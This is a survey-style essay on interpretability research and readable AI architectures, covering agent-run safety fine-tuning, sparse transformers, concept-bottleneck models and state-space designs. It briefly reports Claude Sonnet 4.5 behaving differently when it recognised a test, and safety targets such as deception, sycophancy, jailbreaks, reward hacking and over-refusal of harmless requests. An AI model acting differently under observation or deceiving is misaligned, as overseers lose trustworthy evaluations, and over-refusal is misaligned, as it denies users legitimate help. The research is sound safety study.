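An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how easily a stated aim can leave something out. Twelve AI agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The version with the highest safety score reached 48, but it was unacceptable because it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable version reached 22. The researchers had expected this problem and included a check for it, and 63 of the 73 rejected versions failed only that check. A perfect list of features might have helped the agents reach the high score sooner, but they couldn't have learned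 from it that the result was useless.

Every method of control needs a target, so this weakness isn't specific to interpretability. Developers can set the target in other ways, such as with written principles and human ratings of answers. Still, the result means that even a perfect understanding of a model would not by itself make the model do what people want.

### Whether complexity rules out understanding

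Some critics think advanced AI systems are too complex for anyone to predict their behavior from a map of their parts. Some systems, such as many ecosystems, may be computationally irreducible, which means that no method can find their future state faster than letting them run. If an AI agent acting in the world is also irreducible, the most efficient way to find out what it will do in some situation is to put it in that situation.

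This doesn't rule out all control. Nobody can predict every move of a much stronger chess player without playing as well, but a programmer can guarantee that a chess program never makes an illegal move by checking each one against the rules. This kind of control requires only a reliable test for the unwanted outcome. The argument is more serious where no such test exists, and most of the harms that worry safety researchers are much harder to define than an illegal move.

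Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also start from complexity. They think explaining a neural network by its neurons and circuits is as misguided as forecasting the weather by following each molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind, perhaps a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such an explanation were adequate, the model could probably have been far smaller. A summary leaves out the rare cases that follow no simple rule, which are often where the risks are.

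Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. Researchers took months to find neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and those neurons explained the model's behavior less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the field's returns "roughly nonexistent" in May 2025, before the newer work on neurons and Goodfire's experiment on hallucination.

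An explanation can be useful even if no one can remember all of it. Aircraft mechanics look up the part they are repairing, and AI agents can search an explanation far longer than a person could read. The objection about rare cases is harder to answer, because a label such as "Colorado" leaves out the kind of exception that Tigges and colleagues found.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks. This method also involves reading and changing activations, so although they doubt premise 1, at least for neurons and circuits, they still think that acting on a model's internals can control it.

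In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts argues against giving up on understanding neural networks. He points out that biologists haven't given up on living things, and says networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This argument is good for a network that processes a fixed text, but weaker for an agent that browses the web and deals with people, because the agent's behaviour also depends on things outside the network.

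### Partial understanding

Nanda once hoped for full understanding too. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025 in a conversation published by 80,000 Hours, he now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. Nanda says in the interview that he has become "a big convert to probes" and wants a portfolio of tools that each give some more confidence that a system is safe.

His team at Google DeepMind set out this approach in late 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommended that researchers pick a task they can measure on today's models as a proxy for a future safety problem. Researchers would try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and invent new ones only if those fail.

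*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector to suppress this recognition and see how the model behaved without it. Using a prompt instead might have spoiled the result. Simple steering worked better than more complex methods, and the researchers didn't need to explain how the model recognised tests. This is good evidence that partial knowledge can be enough for a limited purpose.

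Defenders of full understanding reply that safety isn't always a limited purpose. Leo Gao, whose position Barez and colleagues summarise, argues that only full understanding can rule out hidden faults. He suggests starting with lenient tests of explanations and making them stricter as methods improve. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that a field which measures itself by practical results will stop trying to understand anything. A comment on the DeepMind post adds that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their theories. Similarly, Clapeyron saw no practical use for his work on thermodynamics. But this argument would justify almost any research, and it gives no guidance about when to stop.

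Barez and colleagues are closer to Nanda's view. They call the assumption that understanding makes models safer "largely untested", and see interpretability as one of several safeguards that should work together. They are particularly concerned about false confidence, and give the example of researchers who examine 30% of a model's computations and announce that it has no deception circuit.

Searching part of a model for a circuit that produces an unwanted behaviour cannot rule the circuit out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the circuit exists, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and researchers would recognise it if they saw it. Finding nothing in 30% of the model would lower the chance only to about 7%, and finding nothing in 90% would lower it to about 1%. Partial knowledge is therefore poor support for a claim that a behaviour never occurs, though it can be enough to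 make the behaviour less common, which developers can confirm by measuring it.

### How AI agents fixed ten failures

The main experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how far developers can get with very little knowledge of a model's internals. They did the work in an Anthropic fellowship programme and published it in August 2026. For each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to retrain a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor.

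The study measured each method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. For example, a method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). They also helped on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

In the seven areas where experienced human researchers proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. For deception, Anthropic reports 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans, though the paper gives 82% for the agents. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

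Most of these methods used ordinary training. Of 1,601 proposals, 56% relied mainly on fine-tuning with example answers and 28% on pairs of better and worse answers. About 24% included activation steering, and the methods for jailbreaks combined fine-tuning with edits to the refusal direction. Steering and these edits use the model's internals, but each needs only one direction, not a list of features or an account of how features interact.

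For sycophancy, the researchers measured what different ingredients added by restricting what the agents could use:

| Methods allowed | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method, including steering | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, a model learns to match the output probabilities of a "teacher" made from the same model. The best method overall steered the teacher's activations away from sycophancy and trained the model to imitate the steered teacher. Steering was the main addition in the last row, so knowing one direction probably accounts for much of the final improvement of nearly 8 points. But this was one run of each kind on one model.

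The fixes also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse in ability but not a moderate loss.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and could change only the training data. With about 2,400 examples, it brought the model's score on a simulated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Because this required no intervention on the model's internals, it counts against premise 4 for failures that developers can already measure.

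The agents could make progress only because each failure had a test that gave them a score. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to need one, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days. Goodfire analysed Olmo's training data and found a behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Finding such behaviours may be a better use of knowledge about a model's internals than fixing failures that already have a test.

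## Architectures built so that their parts can be read and set

Most methods of control start from an ordinary network, and people then have to work out what its parts do. A developer could instead choose an architecture or training constraint that makes the parts easy to understand from the start. The developer can set a part's meaning in advance, or limit the network so that whatever meaning a part learns is easy to find. Gradient routing is related to these methods, but it only assigns a task to a region of the network and doesn't make anything inside that region readable.

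### Named concepts and quieter neurons

In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts named concepts in one layer and computes its answer only from that layer. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the answers, and the loss has one term for errors in the concepts and another for errors in the answer.

In the simplest version the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts. Suppose a network scores the likelihood of flu as

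score = 2 × fever + 1 × cough − 3 × rash

and reads a patient's notes as fever 0.9, cough 0.8 and rash 0.7. The score is 0.5. A doctor who knows that the "rash" is sunburn can set it to 0, which raises the score to 2.6. The doctor can also calculate this change before making it. If the concept layer really means what its labels say, premises 1 and 2 hold for this last step by construction. The price is that someone has to choose the concepts and label the training data with them.

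In 2022 Anthropic tried to make ordinary neurons more readable without naming anything. Its SoLU (softmax linear unit) replaces the function σ in the hidden layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

With four neurons, the values (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2) become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature with its own neuron stays almost unchanged, while a feature spread over several neurons shrinks, so training favors giving features their own neurons. More neurons became readable, but the design needed a further step that scaled the layer's activations back up. Some features also seemed to remain as small values spread over many neurons, where they were harder to find than before.

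### Transformers with almost all their weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every neuron reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers without most of these connections. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

After every training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each table and sets the others to zero. For example, if a table holds 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 and the program keeps two weights, 0.9 and −0.7 remain. If the next step raises the third weight from 0 to 0.8, that weight replaces −0.7, so training can still change which connections exist. The program starts with a full network and gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps over the first half of training.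 It also allows only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over much of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues expected this to produce smaller circuits, and they tested it on models trained to predict Python code. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark at the end of a string.

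For each task, a search program looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it. A node is a neuron, one number inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream. The program froze every other node at its average value. The remaining nodes had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. The size of the circuit was the number of nonzero weights connecting these nodes.

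By this measure, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers did the reverse and removed only the circuit, the model did very badly at the task. The small circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It works like this:

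1. The first MLP layer has a neuron that is positive on either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
3. The last token always sends out the same positive query, so it attends to the token with the large key, which is the opening mark.
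4. The head copies the value from there. A positive value makes the model close the string with a double mark, and a negative one with a single mark.

For example, suppose the query is 1, the key at the opening mark is 6, and the keys at 19 other tokens are 0. The head then gives the opening mark about 95% of its attention. If the value at the opening mark is −1 and the other values are 0, the head outputs about −0.95, and the model writes a single mark.

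The researchers could predict mistakes from another circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. In a passage of 20 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10, so a threshold of 0.075 separates them. In a passage of 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so the model can be expected to mistake the nested list for a flat one. An unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment should make it mistake a flat list for a nested one.

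Both predictions were correct for the full model, not just for the isolated circuit. The trick with long lists also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. This strongly supports premise 2, because the researchers inferred a failure on unusual inputs from the mechanism before they looked for it. They could not have inferred it from a label such as "open bracket".

The evidence is limited, though. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about a day each. Even in these models, some nodes serve several functions. The six numbers that make up the main part of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so it would be hard to find that circuit without already knowing the task.

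*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. A single weight can still take part in several circuits and do something different in each.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips get most of their speed by multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits, which have to handle scattered weights. Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but that sparse models can never be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions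 of nonzero weights.

They therefore tried using a sparse model to control an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model to match the computations of an ordinary model that was already trained, with a "bridge" at each layer that translates activations between the two. They then changed one readable number in the sparse model, translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary model. Changing the number for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect. These are two edits in a four-layer model, but they suggest that a readable design could help control the model people run without replacing it.

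### Language models with named concepts

A model needs more information to write a sentence than any short list of concepts can hold, although a short list of symptoms may be enough for a diagnosis. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, addressed this by adding a second layer, whose units have no names, alongside the layer of named concepts. They converted Llama 3 8B, an existing open model, so that both layers feed the final prediction.

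The unnamed layer gives the model a way around the bottleneck. If that layer also encodes that a text is about sport, the model can work without the neuron named "sport", and turning that neuron up will do little. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed layer, while training the unnamed layer to make the classifier fail.

To test control, they set one named neuron to 100 and the others to 0, had the model generate text without a prompt, and used another model to check whether the text belonged to the intended class.

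| Texts used for training | Number of classes | Success with the extra training | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% |
| News (AG News) | 4 | 85% | 52% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 14 | 76% | 21% |

Reliable control required both naming a neuron and removing the information it carried from the rest of the layer.

The converted models recognised concepts in text almost as accurately as ordinary fine-tuned ones, with gaps of less than 1 percentage point. Sun and colleagues also describe the writing as similar in quality, but this is generous in some cases. They measured how poorly another language model predicted the text, so a lower score is better. On Yelp reviews the score worsened from 6.6 for the ordinary model to 13.0 for the converted one, while on encyclopedia entries it improved slightly, from 41.5 to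 37.6. The test was also easy in one respect, because a model with 2 to 14 concepts can control very little of what it writes.

### Steerling-8B and its 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, appears to be the largest language model trained from the start with named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. The 8-billion-parameter model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens in a passage instead of always predicting the next one.

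The company first built a list of concepts using a pipeline of AI models, which collected hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into 33,732 concepts, and labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text. To check the concepts' names, people looked at the words most associated with a concept and rated how well different names fitted, without knowing where the names came from. The pipeline's names scored 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people scored 3.50, but the comparison covered only 34 concepts. In an earlier stage, in 17% of responses, people said the words were too incoherent to suggest any concept.

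The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It splits the final list of numbers h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + leftover

The model multiplies each concept's direction by the concept's strength. Because the output step is linear, each token's score is the sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a leftover. Suppose "verdict" scores 5, with 3 from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the leftover. If the named concept "criminal trials" supplies 2 of the 3 points from named concepts, halving its strength lowers the score by exactly 1, as long as nothing else changes.

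The three parts add up to h exactly because the leftover is defined as whatever the concepts miss, so they would do so even if the concepts were meaningless. The share of the prediction that comes from the concepts matters more. Madsen and colleagues report 87.6%, but that figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. Removing the leftover would have raised the share to 100%, but the team kept it because removing it in a trial made the model much worse.

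The module also doesn't show how the earlier layers selected the concepts. Those layers are an ordinary transformer, and Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim people can understand the whole model. Like the chess analyst with a label for every feature, someone using Steerling can see that "criminal trials" contributed to a word without knowing why the earlier layers selected that concept.

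Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), suggested that developers could replace thousands of safety training examples by turning concepts up or down. The company's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* demonstrates adding a concept, suppressing one, and combining several. The later paper measured how well steering works on 72 randomly chosen concepts, comparing it with a prompt that named and described the concept. The test used a version of the model from late in its first stage of training, and another model rated the text from 0 to 2 on each measure.

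| Method | Concept present | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was worse and prompting did better overall. Ordinary steering has the same problem, but here the concept's direction and label were already known, which counts against the idea that finding the right direction is the main obstacle to control. Madsen and colleagues attribute the weak result to the model not having been steered during training. The method adds the concept's direction in earlier layers, which had learned to work without it.

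Suppressing a concept by subtracting its direction also made some unrelated tokens more likely. A direction raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, and subtracting it reverses both effects. For example, subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" made "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The team fixed this by subtracting only the part that promotes tokens. This was possible because they could read the concept's effect on every token directly from the weights, so here the readable design did make control more precise.

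### Experts with one subject each

Separating subjects is more natural in a mixture-of-experts model, because its router already sends each token to only a few experts. If one expert handled all the chemistry and nothing else, a developer could tell from the router's choices when the model was using chemistry, and could remove the model's knowledge of chemistry by deleting that expert.

Ordinary training doesn't require the router to divide text among experts by subject. The router learns whatever division lowers the loss, which may follow punctuation or word endings instead. Routing that looks selective isn't good evidence of specialization either, as inneratom-ai's test with clustered tokens showed. Designers can impose a division by subject by deciding which text trains which expert, as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* does with hazardous material. But then they need labels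 for the text, and they know only which subject the expert was assigned. What happens inside it may be as hard to follow as in any other network.

Gao and colleagues want to combine experts with sparse weights. The combination might take less compute to run. They think it might also reduce superposition, because a model that uses only some of its weights on each token can have more weights in total without using them all for overlapping computations. They haven't tested this.

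### An image model that became readable

All these designs accept some restriction to be readable. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers studied closely, suggests that such restrictions may not always be necessary. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. The retrained model was no larger and was trained on the same data, but 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

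Cammarata's explanation is that the old architecture had a learning problem. Its later layers "overflowed", and weak interpretability tools made them look worse than they were. Cammarata also trained versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a good test of the rival explanation that networks mix unrelated features because they run out of neurons. If that were right, the small versions should contain many such mixtures, but Cammarata reports that they didn't. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

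The essay also reinterprets a famous example. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs, which they took as a case of superposition. Cammarata now says the network wasn't storing the car in those neurons, because no later neuron reads that combination back out. They published no other circuit of this kind, and Cammarata doesn't know of anyone else who has.

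If this is right, the usual trade-off between readability and performance doesn't hold for at least one network, and some of the mess researchers have tried to untangle with SAEs came from poor design. Readability was a side effect of changes people made for other reasons, so developers might get some of it without aiming for it.

But "easily interpretable" is largely the judgement of one researcher who had already formed a view about neurons. An image classifier is also a favourable case. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 named categories, such as kinds of dog and car, and its last layer comes just before that decision, so one would expect neurons there to correspond to things people can recognise. The later layers of a language model may have to represent an argument's structure or what a character in a story knows, which are harder to show in pictures or sum up in a phrase. Cammarata's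 figures for language models point the same way as the image result, but they come from an audit of existing models, not from an experiment that changed only the architecture.

Readable neurons don't guarantee small circuits. Cammarata's results and Gao's can both be right if ordinary networks have mostly sensible neurons but use many of them for each task. In that case, better architectures would give people good labels without a trade-off, but a short account of how the parts work together would still require one. A readable neuron in an image classifier is also no evidence about whether people can safely set a neuron in a model that acts in the world.

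### Whether readable models will stay behind

Developers are unlikely to use a readable model if an ordinary one is much better for the same money. This objection looks decisive for sparse weights at present. If the computing power available to developers grew fourfold a year, a sparse model that needed 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as an ordinary model would be about three to five years behind, even if the method worked at any size. Gao and colleagues accept this and propose building readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, from 2020, to learn what kinds of circuits to look for in stronger ones. They also suggest attaching a sparse model to an ordinary one only for a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

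A concept module lowers performance much less. Steerling-8B's benchmark scores were within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts, because Steerling also had less training and generates text differently. In an unrelated problem, its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell by about a quarter from its peak during training, which the team blamed on hiding too many tokens in the later stages.

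Madsen and colleagues ran a better test by training smaller models with and without the module on the same data. In the next-token models, ten times as much computing power lowered the best achievable loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it, so the penalty didn't grow with size in this range. The improvement was faster with the module partly because the list of concepts stayed the same length at every size. The module took up about 89% of the smallest models, which had 10 million parameters, and this hurt their performance. At 8 billion parameters it takes up about 4%. The team used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

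These results make it hard to argue that every readable design must fall further and further behind. But the named-concept module has a small penalty partly because it labels only some of the information that reaches the last step and passes the rest through, while sparse weights restrict every layer. We therefore can't infer much from it about the penalty for making a large model readable throughout.

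### What a named part may contain besides its name

A concept layer can also fail without obvious signs. Training pushes the layer to match its labels and the whole network to get the answer right, and a concept strength between 0 and 1 can encode extra information that helps it do so. Researchers call this concept leakage.

Suppose a network reads "fever" as 0.90 in patients with flu and 0.95 in patients with malaria. Both values look like a clear yes. But if the next step computes

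malaria score = 20 × (fever − 0.925)

the score is −0.5 for flu and +0.5 for malaria, so the network is using "fever" to pass on a diagnosis. Now a doctor confirms that the flu patient has a fever and sets the value to 1. The malaria score jumps to 1.5. The doctor made a correct statement about the patient, and it produced a wrong diagnosis.

Madsen and colleagues give the example of a part named "sports" that also contains information about gender. The model's own accounting would correctly predict the effect of changing this part, and only the name would be wrong. Checking the arithmetic therefore can't reveal such leakage.

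*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer describe their images, and training the network again. If predictions depend on the meaning of the concepts, the retrained network should do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten image categories and 1% with a hundred. A higher score means that the concept layer is leaking, or carrying information other than the concepts' meaning. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage on this test or on a second one that compared the network's concept predictions with the true concepts. This shows that leakage is avoidable in image classifiers, where a fixed list of concepts can be enough to classify an image.

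In language models, information about a named concept can also sit outside the part named for it. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, control became far less reliable when the unnamed layer could keep a copy. Another of their tests shows how hard it is to tell whether a neuron's name covers everything it responds to. They removed the concept "overpriced" from a model that classified Yelp reviews, and its classification of 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. Another model judged that 79% of these reviews did complain about the price. The other 21% may be mistakes by the judge, or the "overpriced" neuron may also have responded to other complaints.

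Early in training, Steerling's designers fed the true concept labels to the output step instead of the model's own estimates, because the labels can't carry hidden extra information. They gradually reduced this to half the time, since the finished model has to rely on its own estimates. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but the penalty detects only linear overlap. If a named reading is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and an unnamed reading is its square, their covariance is zero, even though the named reading determines the unnamed one.

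Even the overlap that the penalty can detect rose sharply in the last third of the first training stage. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the two parts had come to share some information, which hadn't happened in their small trials. A developer who weakened a named concept in such a model might leave a working copy among the unnamed ones.

The shuffled-label test would be a good check, but it requires retraining the model, and the first stage of Steerling's training took about 161,000 hours of processor time. Developers could run the test on small versions, though the result might not apply to the full model. For the full model, they could turn a named concept down and train a probe to detect it in everything that remains. A successful probe wouldn't prove that the model uses the remaining copy of the concept, but it would show them where to try the next ablation.

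## Architectures improved by what was found inside models

According to premise 5, knowing why a mechanism works or fails should help developers choose a better architecture. Several designs since 2022 test this claim. For each one, it matters whether the finding came before the design, because a later explanation can't have guided the choice.

### How a transformer looks up what it has just read

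A transformer given "A 4, B 3, A" tends to continue with 4, even if nothing in its training linked A to 4. Induction heads produce much of this behavior. They are attention heads that complete the pattern "X Y … X" with Y, whatever X and Y are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), from Anthropic, argues that they play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a pattern or task from its prompt without changing its weights.

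The mechanism normally takes two attention layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a head attends from each token to the one before it and copies forward what that token was. The stream at 4 now also contains "comes after A", and the stream at 3 contains "comes after B".
2. At the last A, an induction head in a later layer sends out a query for "comes after A". The key at 4 matches.
3. The head copies the value at 4, which raises the score of 4 as the next token.

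If the matching key scores 6 and the other four tokens score 0, the head puts about 99% of its attention on the 4.

Ablation supports this account. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when the output of all induction heads was set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

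### Building recall into a cheaper layer

Attention compares every token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model (SSM) avoids this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

yᵢ = Cxᵢ + Duᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at token i, xᵢ is the state, yᵢ is the output, and training sets the tables A, B, C and D. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. But in 2022, these models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

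To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, turned to two small tasks that the induction-head research had connected with in-context learning. In one, the model has to recall the token that followed a special marker. In the other, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then has to give the value that goes with "a". They trained two-layer models on both and measured accuracy in percent:

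| Task | Guessing | S4D (SSM) | Gated State Spaces (SSM) | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token after a marker | 5.0 | 35.6 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Value for a key | 25.0 | 86.0 | 78.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older SSMs couldn't reliably store the token that follows a particular event or compare tokens in different places. They designed the H3 layer to do both:

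output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and Q, K and V are queries, keys and values, as in attention. The shift SSM keeps the last few tokens, so A is still available when the layer reaches 4. Multiplying the two links the value to its key, and the diagonal SSM stores the result. When A appears again, multiplying by its query retrieves the value.

A simplified version with two numbers in its state shows the steps. Let the key for A be (1, 0) and the key for B be (0, 1). After "A 4, B 3" the state is

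4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 3)

The query for A is also (1, 0), so the layer reads out 4 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 4.

The team then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The transformer scored 20.6, the better of the older SSMs scored 24.0, and H3 scored 21.0, which closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between the older SSM and the transformer.

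The finding clearly came before the design here. But the best model was a hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest. It scored 19.6 (lower is better), while the older Gated State Spaces design with the same two attention layers scored 19.8. Once a model had some attention, the specially designed layer improved the score by only 0.2 points.

### Choosing what to remember

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, used similar tasks to look for a more general fault. The tables in earlier SSMs are the same for every token, so the model can't decide from a token's content whether to store it. Mamba computes some of them from the current token. In the simplest case the state follows

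hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

where gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. Suppose the state starts at 0 and the model reads a 4 followed by two filler words, for which x is 0. With g fixed at 0.5, the state goes to 2, 1 and 0.5. If g is 1 at the 4 and 0 at the filler words, the state stays at 4.

This change alone raised accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0% on a task that required copying some tokens and ignoring others. Gu and Dao also trained Mamba on an induction task with sequences of 256 tokens, and it made no mistakes on sequences of about a million. On standard language tests, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3%, compared with 59.1% for Pythia, a transformer of the same size, and 61.7% for a Pythia model more than twice as large. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

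It is debatable how much interpretability contributed to this. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2024 that the induction-head work had helped Gu and Dao see what a linear state could not model. But Chan gives that work limited credit, because studying how models do on toy tasks is an old idea and Gu and Dao didn't use the specific tests in Anthropic's paper. The selective copying task is also a variation on a 2016 task.

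A reply to Chan calls the million-token result somewhat misleading. Mamba only has to store the relevant token, and a state of fixed size can't store an unlimited amount of text. The small H3 example has the same limit. If the text also contains "C 6", and the key for C is (0.6, 0.8), the state becomes (7.6, 7.8), and the query for A returns 7.6 instead of 4. Three keys have to overlap in two dimensions, much as features do in superposition. Attention avoids this by storing every token's key and value separately, which is also why it needs more memory and compute as the text gets longer.

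### Where the missing performance was

By 2023, several designs without attention had perfect scores on recall tests but predicted real text worse than transformers. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models on the same data to find where the gap lay. Most of the models without attention were gated convolutions, which mix each token with earlier ones using fixed weights for each distance.

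"Zoology" (Arora et al., 2023) separated out the tokens that a model could predict by recalling something earlier in the passage. A token counted if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the passage and was rare in the training data. For example, if a passage has explained that "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries", a model can use this to predict "worries" after "no" when the phrase comes up again. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average performance gap between gated convolution models and transformers. On them, a transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion.

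The earlier tests had missed the problem because they asked one question per text and used a small vocabulary. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder version:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The right answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. To find the earlier keys, a model has to look back 10 tokens for A, 8 for C and 16 for B. Attention can do this easily because it searches by content, whereas a convolution's fixed weights have to cover every possible distance. In tests on texts of up to 512 tokens, attention solved the task at every length with 64 numbers per token, while the gated convolutions needed about as many numbers per token as the text had tokens.

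The team then tested the diagnosis by giving a simple convolution model three attention layers and restricting which tokens could use them. These are the perplexities at about 360 million parameters:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| Convolutions only | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| With attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 |
| With attention at tokens seen before | 9.54 | 2.35 |
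| With attention at every token | 8.59 | 1.95 |

Using attention only at tokens that had already appeared closed about 94% of the overall gap, while using it at random tokens made the model worse. In a smaller model, attention at random tokens helped, but much less. This is the sort of control premise 5 needs, because it compares a change guided by the diagnosis with a similar change made without it.

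Interpretability deserves limited credit here, for two reasons. Arora and colleagues found the problem by sorting predictions, without looking at any activations. The best model in the table also uses ordinary attention at every token in those three layers, which a developer could have tried without any diagnosis. Others had already built such hybrids and found that they worked, but hadn't explained why.

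### What hybrid models kept

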